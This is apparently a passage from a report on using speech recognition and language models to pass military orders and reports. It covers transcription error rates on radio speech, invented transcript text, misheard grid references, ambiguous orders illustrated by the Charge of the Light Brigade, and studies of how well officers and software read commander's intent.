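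In a passage that Wong quotes, Naval War College professor Milan Vego describes a different cause of delay, a strong temptation to keep expanding the commander's estimate (the staff's written assessment of the situation). He says the aim should be a "quick and good decision". On his account, a headquarters could speed up without new software by asking for less in the estimate. A tool that returns 300 options for each problem could worsen the habit he criticises.

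A commander can use the time saved by faster planning to gather more information instead of acting sooner. Suppose a force has to be in position at 0600 and the planning cycle takes 60 minutes. The commander must then plan from what the headquarters knows at 0500. If a faster interface cuts the cycle to 42 minutes, the commander can wait until 0518 for another drone to pass over the target or for an ally to confirm whose vehicles are there. This meets much of the critics' objection, since the commander gets fresher information without bringing the attack forward. But it works only when the commander controls the timetable, which is usually not the case when the force is under attack.

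## How often do machines mishear orders and reports?

General-purpose speech recognition software often gets half or more of the words in real radio traffic wrong. Engineers can cut that to about one word in ten by training the software further on the same kind of speech, but the error rate rises again when the accents and vocabulary change. These results come from tests on the speech of police officers and air traffic controllers, because there seems to be no public test on battlefield orders. Some recognisers also write fluent sentences when nobody has spoken.

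### What word error rate measures

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for a speech recogniser. It adds up the words that a transcript substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I) and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose an officer says "Bravo Two do not cross the bridge before Alpha calls". The order has ten words, so any single error gives a WER of 10 percent:

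| Error in the transcript | WER | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| "the" is missing | 10% | None |
| "Bravo Ten" instead of "Bravo Two" | 10% | The order goes to the wrong unit |
| "not" is missing | 10% | Bravo Two receives an order to cross |

A WER can exceed 100 percent, because a recogniser can insert more words than the speaker said. It is a poor guide to how many orders are transcribed correctly. If every word had an independent 10 percent chance of error, only 35 percent of ten-word orders would be error-free. Real errors tend to cluster in the worst transmissions, so more orders than that would be error-free, but the rest would each contain several errors.

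Some researchers give more weight to errors in important words. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, tested software for ambulance crews and counted errors in diagnoses, procedures and drug names separately. In one of their examples, "Administer 1 mg adrenaline intravenously" becomes a different treatment if the software writes "intramuscularly", although four of the five words are right. An army could score call signs, numbers, places and negatives separately in the same way.

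Another approach is to check whether the transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven widely used speech recognisers. On Chinese speech mixed with English, the recogniser Nova 2 had an error rate of 33.7 percent by the usual kind of count but 68.4 percent on the measure of meaning. A single inserted sound can reverse the meaning, as when "no I can" becomes "no I can't".

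### Results on radio speech

Police radio is probably the closest public substitute for battlefield radio traffic. Officers speak in short bursts, identify themselves by number, use local code words and interfere with each other if they talk at once. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, collected about 62,000 transmissions (46 hours) from the Chicago police and had people transcribe them. Whisper large-v3, a free recogniser from OpenAI that many products use, had a WER of 50.8 percent on them. A recogniser from the NeMo family did about as badly until the researchers trained it further on 33 hours of the Chicago audio, which cut its WER to 27.3 percent.

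The software's error rate of 27.3 percent is close to the 26 to 29 percent by which two people's transcripts of the same audio typically differed. In about 13 percent of transmissions, a transcriber marked a stretch as unintelligible. The comparison is rough because the people could listen to long recordings, while the software got one transmission at a time. Still, part of the software's measured error reflects doubt about what the officers said.

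The best result on military-owned data comes from the Republic of Singapore Air Force. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 37 hours of air traffic control speech with Southeast Asian accents. Its WER on held-out recordings of the same kind was 9.82 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for a version more than three times as large that was fine-tuned the same way. The small version's result is encouraging for armies that need to run software in a vehicle, because that version needs only about two gigabytes of memory.

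The low error rate did not carry over to other controllers. On two collections of mostly European air traffic speech, the small model got 51 and 57 percent of words wrong. Engineers had earlier fine-tuned Whisper on one of those collections and reached a word error rate of 1.19 percent, while the untuned large-v3 model had an error rate of 80 percent on it. A word error rate in a product brochure therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the software was trained on.

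| Speech | Software | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police radio | Whisper large-v3, untuned | 50.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Chicago police radio | NeMo model, tuned on Chicago police radio | 27.3% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Southeast Asian air traffic control | Whisper Small, untuned | 122.6% | Wee and colleagues |
| Southeast Asian air traffic control | Whisper Small, tuned on it | 9.8% | Wee and colleagues |
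| German, Swiss and French air traffic controllers | The same tuned model | 51.1% | Wee and colleagues |

Some of the highest error rates may be partly due to formatting. If a controller says "three five" and the software writes "35", a strict count can score it as an error even though the number is right.

The same pattern appeared six years before the Chicago study. *Automatic speech recognition for launch control center communication using recurrent neural networks* (2018) reports that four existing recognisers got between 31 and 53 percent of words wrong on speech from NASA's launch control centre, while software customised for the job got 18 percent wrong. The paper attributes the errors to the controllers' specialised abbreviations and word order.

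Fine-tuning fails when there is too little to train on. RescueSpeech, one of the six systems that Moser and colleagues tested, was trained on about 1.6 hours of German rescue dialogue. It had the highest WER of the six, 52 percentage points above that of the best system, a Swiss product trained on several thousand hours of speech. Armies have plenty of radio traffic, but secrecy rules can keep it from the engineers who need it. Wee and colleagues suggest using public recordings of civilian air traffic radio as a fallback, though these would help an air force more than an infantry battalion.

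### Why recognisers get words wrong

The effect of background noise on recognition errors depends on how much louder the speech is than the noise. Moser and colleagues took 99 computer-voiced emergency dialogues in German and added four kinds of background sound at five volumes. When the speech was at least 8 decibels louder than the noise, the noise added less than two percentage points to the word error rate (WER). When the speech was 3 decibels louder, the noise added about six points, and when the noise was slightly louder than the speech, it added almost 20. A microphone held close to the lips picks up more voice and less engine noise, which is one reason the 75-decibel limit for voice control mentioned earlier depends on the microphone.

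The WER also varied with the kind of noise. It was eight points higher in a crowded indoor space such as a railway station than in road traffic, but only two points higher inside an ambulance. None of the four sounds resembles gunfire or a tracked vehicle. The test also used computer voices, which may have made it too easy. When Tay and colleagues compared real children's speech with a synthetic imitation reading the same words, Whisper large-v3 got 21.7 percent of the real speech wrong but only 3.7 percent of the imitation.

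**Radio links.** Radios and telephones transmit a narrow band of frequencies, which removes some of the sound that distinguishes consonants. When Tay and colleagues applied landline compression to English sentences, the average word error rate (WER) rose from 4.1 to 10.4 percent. Digital radios can also lose runs of data when the signal fades.

Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, tested how lost data affects recognition of the phonetic alphabet. A computer voice read out car number plates using words such as "Alpha" and "Bravo", and the researchers damaged the recordings with error bursts of different lengths. Twenty-nine people recruited online typed what they heard. The researchers also ran the recordings through Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper, and wrote a program to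 match each transcribed word to the nearest word in the alphabet.

People did better in almost every condition, and their lead grew as the bursts got longer. Whisper matched them only on the least damaged recordings. Current recognisers may do better than the ones tested, which date from about 2023, but trained radio operators may also do better than these listeners, who weren't trained. Software may therefore mishear a bad signal that a soldier can follow.

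If a transmission loses its first word, "hold fire" can become "fire". A recogniser may also invent an ending for a sentence that breaks off. When Tay and colleagues cut English recordings in mid-sentence or mid-word, the seven recognisers scored between 6 and 12 percent on the measure of changed or invented meaning. The recognisers did worse on complete utterances of fewer than six words, scoring between 20 and 39 percent, with word error rates of 39 to 74 percent. Many urgent military commands are that short. People who listened to the study's full set of difficult recordings averaged 4.7 percent errors, so the speech was clear enough to understand.

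Accented English is no longer much of a problem on clear recordings. The seven recognisers had word error rates between 2 and 7 percent on it, although several got more than half of regional Mandarin wrong. The Singapore results suggest that an accent does more harm when combined with radio noise and specialised phrases. Allied headquarters have all three. NATO has long had a collection of English recordings by Canadian, German, Dutch and British speakers for research on the problem.

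A recogniser tends to replace jargon with common words because it picks the most probable words for the sounds. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) describes this error even in nearly noiseless recordings, usually involving a word that sounds the same as the rare term. A patrol's "wadi", a dry riverbed, might become "what he". In Chicago, the untuned recognisers had trouble with "robert", a police code word for the night shift.

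**Stress.** Frightened people tend to talk faster, higher and louder. Loud speech can overload a microphone, which flattens the peaks of the sound. When Tay and colleagues simulated this, average WER on English conversation rose from 20 to 31 percent. The Chicago recordings presumably include officers in danger, but the researchers didn't score those moments separately, so the effect of fear on recognition is mostly unmeasured. That effect matters more to an army than to almost any other user.

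Removing noise from radio audio before recognition often increases errors. Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) collected real operational radio traffic in Latvian and tested several ways of cleaning it up. Some made the audio sound better to people but helped the recognisers little, and the error rate often rose. They attribute most of the errors to speech that differed from the software's training data, and a smaller part to poor sound. Srivastava and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between sound quality and errors. An army with a limited budget should probably collect and transcribe its own radio traffic before buying noise filters.

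One kind of processing, voice activity detection, did help consistently in the Latvian study. It finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser.

### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can invent words when nobody is speaking. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder, through the speech recogniser Whisper. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of those were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses.

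*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains why Whisper transcribes words that nobody said. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio gives it little guidance, it continues with whatever text is likely, such as "thank you for watching". It was trained to write fluent text and is bad at stopping.

Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9 percent of the 42 empty-room clips Zolkepli played it, and for 97 percent of the music clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88 percent on a different set of recordings without speech (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3 percent for the same model. The results depend on the clips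 and on what counts as invented text. If a lone full stop counts, Whisper invented text for all of Zolkepli's speech-free clips.

Newer recognisers still invent text, though less often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several recognisers on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files, and the paper's own model did so for 4.5 percent. In *Back to Basics*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had one of the high scores for invented or altered meaning on short utterances, at 27.3 percent in English.

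*NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports much lower rates for a rival model, FireRedASR2S-LLM, which invented text in between 0.01 and 1.8 percent of samples, depending on the type of speech. These figures exclude one benchmark whose unreliable labels on short clips had raised every model's rate. The samples also all came from speech benchmarks, whereas an open microphone in a vehicle would pick up a great deal of audio with no speech in it. For example, if there were 500 such clips a day, a 25 percent rate would produce about 125 false entries, and a 4.5 percent rate about 22. Push-to-talk radios would send far fewer clips without speech.

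Training a speech recognition model to write nothing during silence can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose makers had added noise to its training data. It wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the silent clips, but it also caught only 41.1 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for Whisper large-v3. When a recording contained the same word or phrase several times in a row, it wrote nothing 58 percent of the time. Soldiers repeat words this way when something is urgent, as in "cease fire, cease fire".

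Zolkepli got a better balance by training on both silence and recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper often invents. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recognized 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 percent of difficult real-world recordings without a voice, down from 99.9 percent. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted the signals inside Whisper while it ran, which cut the rate of invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 percent with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

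An army can't rely on someone noticing invented text later, because it reads like any other text. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested LLMs on finding invented passages from the transcript alone. Their F1 score was 32.8 percent, where 100 percent would mean finding every invented passage with no false alarms. The LLMs were small and are no longer current, but a better one would face the same difficulty, because "two vehicles moving north" is something a patrol could plausibly say, and only the recording can show that nobody said it.

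Reliability also depends on how a company installs the software. Whisper comes with settings that discard text when the audio probably contains no speech. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer them. The same recogniser could therefore pass a laboratory test with these settings and then produce nonsense in the field without them.

### One wrong digit in eight

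The order to Eagle Two placed the bridge at grid 1234 5678. Suppose a recogniser gets each digit right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all eight digits right 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸), so about one grid reference in 13 will be wrong. At 95 percent accuracy per digit, about a third of the references would be wrong. To get 99 references in 100 right, the recogniser would need 99.87 percent accuracy per digit.

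How much harm a wrong digit does depends on its position in its group of four:

| Position of the wrong digit | How far an error of one moves the point |
|---|---|
| First | 10 km |
| Second | 1 km |
| Third | 100 m |
| Fourth | 10 m |

At 99 percent accuracy per digit, a headquarters that handles 200 references a day would record about 15 of them incorrectly, about four by 10 kilometres or more. WER would not show how large these errors were, since an error of 10 metres and one of 10 kilometres count equally.

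Assuming that digit errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic, because a burst of lost data is likely to damage neighbouring digits together. For the same accuracy per digit, fewer references would then be wrong, but each wrong reference would contain more wrong digits.

Losing digits can be worse than mishearing them. If the "3" and "4" drop out of 1234 5678, the remaining six digits form a valid but less precise reference, 125 678, which marks a point 11 kilometres north of the bridge. Software would catch this error if it required eight digits, but not if it accepted references of any standard length.

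In the Chicago results, reported in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Whisper's most common errors included "twenty" for "two" and "thirty" for "three". Some of these may be harmless, because "two three" and "twenty-three" contain the same digits. The fine-tuned NeMo model made fewer errors, but the most frequent that remained included "six" for "two" and "two" for "three", which both produce a valid reference to the wrong place.

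### How voice traffic becomes a report

Software processes reports in much the same steps as orders but enters the results in a form. It splits the radio traffic into separate transmissions, transcribes each one, identifies the type of report and copies the details into fields. U.S. soldiers, for example, report an enemy sighting in a format called SALUTE, which stands for size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment.

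Suppose a patrol radios at 0420: "Two tanks, correction, three tanks, stopped by the ford about ten minutes ago, possibly friendly." The transcript could be perfect, with a WER of zero, and the form could still contain four mistakes:

| Field | Wrong entry | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Two tanks | The software took the first number and ignored the correction |
| Location | The patrol's own position | "The ford" wasn't in the map data, so the software used the radio's GPS position |
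| Time | 0420 | The software used the time of the transmission |
| Unit | Enemy | The form had no option for "possibly friendly", so a default value stayed in place |

Such errors are hard to avoid in medical records. Armies want medics to be able to dictate treatment notes while their hands are busy, but the closest public tests involve civilian ambulances and hospitals. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings*, compared four commercial engines on 40 simulated ambulance calls. They checked the transcripts against 23 categories of the patient record, which is more useful than measuring WER alone because it shows which parts of the record contain errors.

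*Developing an AI platform for voice-input medical records in Polish* reports that resuscitation was the hardest event to record and interpret, so the developers in Poland created a protocol for how the resuscitation team communicates. Soldiers already report in fixed formats, but speech software may fail when someone under fire abandons the format.

Information is easily lost when it fits none of a form's fields. Moser and colleagues built their medical score from official lists of diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and acknowledge that it leaves out everyday expressions such as "no pulse" and "short of breath". A military form with a fixed list of activities could similarly omit the remark "they look lost", even though an intelligence officer might find it the most interesting part of the report.

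Automatic transcripts lose signs of doubt just as easily. The people who transcribed the Chicago recordings put brackets around words they were only 50 to 90 percent sure of and marked stretches they couldn't understand. The researchers removed the brackets before they trained and scored the software. Neither Whisper nor the untuned NeMo models could label speech as unintelligible, so they had to write something or leave a gap. Custom models with such a label often used it in the wrong place. A form filled in by one of these recognisers would contain an unqualified number where a duty officer with a bad signal would write "possibly three".

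The software must also identify who sent each report. Chicago officers identify themselves by the area they patrol, so "fourteen twelve" is the car on beat 1412. If the software gets the call sign wrong, it attaches an otherwise correct report to the wrong unit and possibly the wrong place. Clipping at the start of a transmission makes this error more likely because speakers usually give their call signs first.

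### An error on a shared map

Once a report is in a database, other software can copy it to every headquarters that uses the same map. Suppose the patrol reports three tanks, and the recogniser gets the first digit of their position wrong by one. A drone then reports the same tanks in the right place. The map now shows six tanks in two groups 10 kilometres apart, and a commander might send a company to block a group that doesn't exist.

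Copies of a false report can also look like independent confirmation. If a brigade includes the false sighting in its evening summary, and software at division turns that summary into a new entry, the division has two reports of the second group from two headquarters, both based on one misheard digit. An analyst can discover this only if each entry records which transmission it came from.

Correcting the first entry may not remove the error. By the time the patrol notices the mistake, planners may have used the wrong position in a course of action, someone may have read it out over another radio network, and an ally may have copied it into a separate system. Errors also spread through handwritten logs, but more slowly, and each person who copies an entry can question why the tanks have moved 10 kilometres.

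## Why are correctly heard orders still misread?

A perfect transcript can still lead to the wrong action, because orders are often ambiguous and leave out much that the speaker takes for granted. People misread orders too. In a study of four U.S. battalions, company commanders who faced an unexpected turn in battle did what their battalion commander intended in 17 of 32 cases, or 11 under stricter scoring. Language software has the same difficulty but lacks a soldier's training, and a model's mistakes can affect every unit that uses it.

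### Freestone's case against natural language

Freestone argues that natural language is a bad medium for commanding machines, and that better models won't fix this because the problem is in the language itself. The argument starts from biology, where communication is an attempt to control another creature's behaviour without force. Bees share nearly identical interests with the sisters they direct to pollen, so their signals are honest and exact. A cat that arches its back at a rival gains by looking bigger than it is. People use one language with friends, strangers and rivals, so it evolved to serve both honesty and deception, and some vagueness is useful to the speaker. A politician, for example, can choose a phrase that means one thing to supporters and another to everybody else.

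Programming languages have no such history. Their designers assumed that the programmer and the machine would always cooperate, and they removed the features that let people hint, hedge and abbreviate. Freestone sorts the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of these features into problems of ambiguity and problems of context. In one of Pinker's examples, a reader learns that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants live in Africa and have tusks. The reader will conclude that Ralph shares Africa with the other elephants but has his own tusks, a difference the reader infers from general knowledge because the sentences don't state it.

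The evolutionary part of the argument is the weakest. It may explain why language is ambiguous, but a soldier and a drone aren't rivals and could use the same words more carefully than rivals do. Freestone also argues that language is ambiguous because ambiguity saves speakers effort. If that is right, a listener with enough context should understand ambiguous orders well, and the case against language interfaces depends on how much context software can get.

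### Three doubtful words in one order

Suppose the software correctly transcribes every word of the earlier order: "Eagle Two, watch the bridge at grid 1234 5678 until 0600, stay west of the river, report any vehicle." At least three of those words could still be misinterpreted and cause the drone to do the wrong thing.

The first unclear word is "bridge". If a road bridge and a railway bridge stand 30 metres apart, the officer's purpose would settle which one matters, but the order doesn't include it. A headquarters that fears tanks probably means the road bridge, while one that fears a supply train probably means the railway bridge. The order also doesn't cover a floating bridge that enemy engineers lay 300 metres upstream at 0300, although the officer would certainly want to know about it.

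An order to report vehicles at a bridge clearly covers trucks, but it might also cover bicycles, horse carts, trains or boats passing underneath. Image-recognition software has its own list of categories, and a list made for city traffic may have no entry for a tractor towing a gun. Software that follows the order literally would not report 200 enemy soldiers crossing on foot, though a human sentry would report them at once.

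An order to "watch" the bridge leaves open whether the drone must stay hidden. People on the bridge will probably notice a drone hovering 60 metres away. Being seen helps if headquarters wants to discourage a crossing, but it does harm if headquarters is preparing an ambush. An infantry observer would normally hide without being told, while a planning program might choose the position with the clearest picture.

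Pinker's five categories all apply to this one short order and the messages that might follow it:

| Source of trouble | Words | Why they are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | "watch" | Observe from hiding, or stand guard in plain view |
| Changing names for one thing | "the bridge", then "the crossing" | The second phrase could mean a nearby ford |
| Near-synonyms | "watch" and "overwatch" | To soldiers, "overwatch" usually includes being ready to fire |
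| Words tied to the situation | "0600" | Local time, or the universal time that many headquarters use |
| Unstated inferences | "report any vehicle" | Once per vehicle, or each time the same one comes back |

The chance of misreading an order grows with each ambiguous word in it. For example, if software picks the intended meaning of "bridge", "vehicle" and "watch" 90 percent of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73 percent of the time.

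### What commanders leave unsaid

A commander's orders don't state everything the commander wants. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes explicit intent, the statement the commander issues, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits behind it. Two commanders could issue identical statements, but one might accept the loss of Eagle Two to keep the bridge in view, while the other might want the drone back for tomorrow.

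Freestone's example of implicit intent, avoiding casualties, comes from Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues' *How a machine can understand the command intent* (2025). They warn that people from different backgrounds may take different things for granted, which makes allied operations harder. For example, a battalion whose government has strict rules about flying near civilians may read "watch the bridge" as including those rules, while the headquarters that sent the order has never heard of them.

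Software that compares plans is one example of the problem. According to Schadd and colleagues, somebody currently has to program the commander's intent into such software by hand, which takes time. Suppose one plan takes 40 minutes and would probably lead to six casualties, while another takes 70 minutes and would probably lead to two. Software that minimises time picks the first. It picks the second only if somebody programs it to treat avoiding one casualty as worth more than 7.5 minutes of delay. No commander puts a figure like that in an order, and many would refuse to give one. The software still applies some figure even if nobody chose it, and that figure is zero if casualties are left out.

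Soldiers learn implicit intent mostly by working together and making mistakes. Orvis and colleagues tried to speed this up with a folding pocket card. Using it, a company commander invents a situation, asks subordinates "what if" questions, and discusses the reasons behind their answers. In a field trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, shared understanding of the commander's intent rose after two hours of use. An army could put the same questions to its planning software and compare the answers with the commander's. This would reveal some unspoken assumptions before an operation, but only for the situations someone thought to ask about.

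### "The guns" at Balaklava

The order that sent the Light Brigade down the wrong valley on 25 October 1854 was written, so mishearing does not explain the mistake. It told the British cavalry to advance quickly, "follow the enemy" and try to stop the Russians from taking away "the guns". Horse artillery could go too, it added, and French cavalry was on the left. It ended with "Immediate".

Lord Raglan, the army's commander, was watching from high ground. According to the National Army Museum, he meant British naval guns that the Russians had captured on the heights that morning. The cavalry commanders, lower down, could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley. The wording of the order fitted both groups of guns. About 670 men charged the battery, and roughly 110 died.

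Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, told the House of Lords in March 1855 that he had read the order carefully, hesitated, and objected that the attack would be useless and dangerous, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In a letter also in Hansard, Raglan used against Lucan his admission that he had asked Captain Nolan, the officer who brought the order, where and what he was to attack, because he could see neither enemy nor guns. By Lucan's account, Nolan waved an arm towards the far end of the valley. Lucan had noticed the ambiguity and asked about it, but Nolan's answer added to the confusion.

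Raglan thought an earlier order had made the meaning plain. It told the cavalry to advance and take any opportunity to recover the heights, with infantry in support. Lucan had understood that the cavalry was there to support the infantry. He had in writing the context that should have explained "the guns", but he and Raglan had read it differently. Software that keeps earlier messages could fail in the same way, by using its own misreading of the first order to interpret the next.

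In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*, a member called Berkeley said that nothing could be "more clear or precise" than Raglan's order, because "follow" could only mean pursuing a retreating force. By then he knew which guns Raglan had meant. People who write test orders for software also know the right answer, so they may not see that their sentence has another meaning.

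A modern command system might have prevented the charge. If its map had shown both groups of guns, it could have found two matches for "the guns" and asked Raglan which he meant, rather than relying on Nolan, who may not have known. Software that simply chose the nearest guns in Lucan's view would have made the same mistake faster, so the system would have to look for a second match.

### When "repeat" means fire again

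Armies give words special meanings to remove some ambiguity, but these can confuse anyone who knows only the ordinary meanings. To an artillery unit, "repeat" means "fire again", so a newcomer who says it after missing a message may bring shells down on a target that friendly troops have since reached.

An LLM learns mostly from civilian text, in which "repeat" nearly always means "say it once more". An artillery observer who calls "repeat" is asking the guns to fire again. If the software displays the last message instead, the infantry waits for artillery fire that doesn't come. Training the software to read every "repeat" as a fire mission would be worse, because it could then treat a request to hear a message again as a call for fire. The correct meaning depends on which radio network carried the word, who was speaking and whether the guns had just fired, and a transcript may contain none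 of this.

Other terms cause less obvious misunderstandings. In military doctrine, to "delay" an enemy means to give up ground slowly to gain time, but a civilian might think it means to wait. Doctrinal dictionaries help, and software can look up a definition more reliably than a tired officer can remember one. However, officers also use these words in their ordinary sense, sometimes in the same conversation, and they don't all know the official definitions. The study of U.S. battalions found battalion and company commanders who disagreed about what some terms meant, including "delay".

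### How well do officers read intent?

Lawrence Shattuck ran that study with four active-duty units: two armour battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staff had a week to write its own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

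Shattuck next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had blocked the companies from doing their assigned task, but the companies could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what each company commander should do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the answers matched. Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

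The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53 percent. In three of these, the company commander had misinterpreted the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In three more, the answer differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 matches remain, or 34 percent.

The sample is too small to give a precise rate. If the 32 episodes are treated as independent, the true rate under the stricter scoring is roughly between 20 and 52 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because each company commander answered twice and each battalion commander set the standard for eight episodes. The reports also described only situations in which the plan no longer fitted. Commanders write intent statements for such situations, but these are harder than the situations ordinary orders cover, so the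 study doesn't show that officers misread two orders in three.

The company commanders who matched generally worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement, and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who didn't match mostly failed to refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned task after events had made it obsolete, and others refused to act without more information. A program can refer to the intent statement every time, which might prevent some of these failures, but it won't help when the statement is poor. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long written intent mostly told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered, the brigade commander explained it aloud in two sentences, which Shattuck thought were clearer.

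The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but those who had served longer did no better. This doesn't fit well with the view of Orvis and colleagues that shared understanding grows slowly with experience. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a benefit from time together, but the result suggests that serving together isn't enough unless people also talk about what the commander wants.

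This difficulty also arises outside the military. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) compares commanders with supervisors in air traffic control and nuclear power plants. In all three jobs, someone at a distance writes a plan that can't foresee every local event, and the people on the spot have to adapt it based on what they think the planner wanted.

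### One misreading in every company

The human results can be used to argue both for and against language software. An army that rejects an interface for misreading one order in ten is comparing it with a perfect reader, which no battalion in the study had. But an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

Suppose ten companies receive the same order and each reader has a 10 percent chance of misreading it. If ten officers make their errors independently, usually no more than two companies go astray, and the others can notice the gap and fill it. The chance that all ten misread the order is one in ten billion. If all ten companies use the same model, and it gives them all the same reading, that chance is one in ten. Both cases average one misreading per order, but in the second, when one company misreads the order, they all do, and the whole brigade ends up in the wrong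 place. The companies might not notice, because each would find its neighbours where it expected them.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Officers who attended the same school share some misunderstandings, and an LLM can interpret the same order differently on different occasions. One advantage of a shared error is that a test team that finds it can correct it for every unit at once, which isn't possible when sixteen company commanders each have a different idea of what the colonel meant.

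### Software and people read the same strategy

*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) compared software with people at extracting intent from ordinary prose. The experiment used the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and fight for territory. Each of 230 people recruited online placed 14 troops, rated how well six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, fitted their plan, and chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent. They then described their strategy in writing. This produced 1,053 descriptions of about 100 words each, and the writer's own goals and constraints served as the correct answers.

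The researchers trained a small language model on these examples and tested it on 30 descriptions it hadn't seen. They gave the same descriptions to 114 new people and to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, with one worked example each.

| Reader | Goals correct (of 6) | Constraints correct (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat both by statistically significant margins. It had trained on about a thousand examples, while the people had read a short tutorial and did not need military experience to take part. The experiment shows that a small model can learn how a particular group of people describes its plans, but not that software understands a commander better than a trained subordinate does.

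The low scores are more informative than the ranking. Even the trained model recovered fewer than half of the goals, although the scoring reduced each one to a choice of five bands, from strongly against to strongly in favour. Tambwekar and colleagues think part of the reason is that people use such scales differently, so one writer's 40 is another's 80. If so, the answer key is partly at fault. But real orders are ambiguous in the same way, since a subordinate told to "protect the bridge if you can" doesn't know how many casualties the bridge is worth. Scores for constraints were higher, perhaps because a constraint either applies or doesn't, and perhaps also because readers apparently got credit for leaving unused slots blank.

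The test may have been too easy in one respect. The writers chose their goals and constraints from a list before they described their strategy, so they may have borrowed the list's wording, which officers speaking freely wouldn't do.

The researchers also found that giving the trained model the writer's troop positions raised its accuracy by about three percentage points on constraints and about one on goals. Those gains are small, since a human reader would expect the positions to matter a great deal. But the trained model had 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so neither model's score is a guide to what an LLM can do in 2026.

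### Noticing doubt, and giving the same answer twice

A command interface should interpret clear sentences accurately, but it should also detect when an order has two plausible meanings and ask for clarification when the difference matters. Freestone notes that some LLM products already ask clarifying questions. But benchmarks like those Schön and colleagues used have one intended meaning per sentence and don't reward flagging ambiguity, so a system that guesses confidently will score as well as one that flags its guesses.

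Asking about every open point in an order would waste time. In principle, a question is worth asking when the chance of a misreading multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the burden of asking. For example, a 5 percent chance of watching the wrong bridge for ten minutes means losing 30 seconds on average, so a 15-second question is worth asking. To apply this rule, software needs a realistic estimate of how likely it is to have misread the order and some idea of the harm. The harm depends on why headquarters wants the bridge watched, which the officer didn't say.

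A separate test should check how the software handles rewording. "Watch the bridge until 0600" and "keep the bridge under observation, finishing at 0600" should produce the same task, while "be at the bridge by 0600" should produce a different one. A test team needs both kinds of pair, because software that ignores small differences in wording will pass the first kind and fail the second. The team should also score consistency separately from accuracy, since a program that always chooses the railway bridge is consistent even when the order means another bridge.

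Two small tests described earlier give some reason for concern. Copilot's list changed, and Stensrud and colleagues traced errors to careless prompts. The effect of wording could be hard to spot in daily use. If software misreads one phrasing in ten, an officer who always uses one of the other nine will think it is reliable, but the officer on the next shift may use the tenth and get a wrong result every time.

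### Does better use of context answer Freestone?

One objection to Freestone is that LLMs now use context much better than the argument allows. An LLM can process the map data, the standing orders and the whole radio log before it interprets a sentence. Its training also helps it infer that elephants don't share tusks and that armies prefer to avoid casualties. Freestone concedes part of this and expects models to keep improving. Training on military language should help them interpret orders, and a model that kept learning from a particular officer would misunderstand that officer less. The paper's firm claim is that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not."

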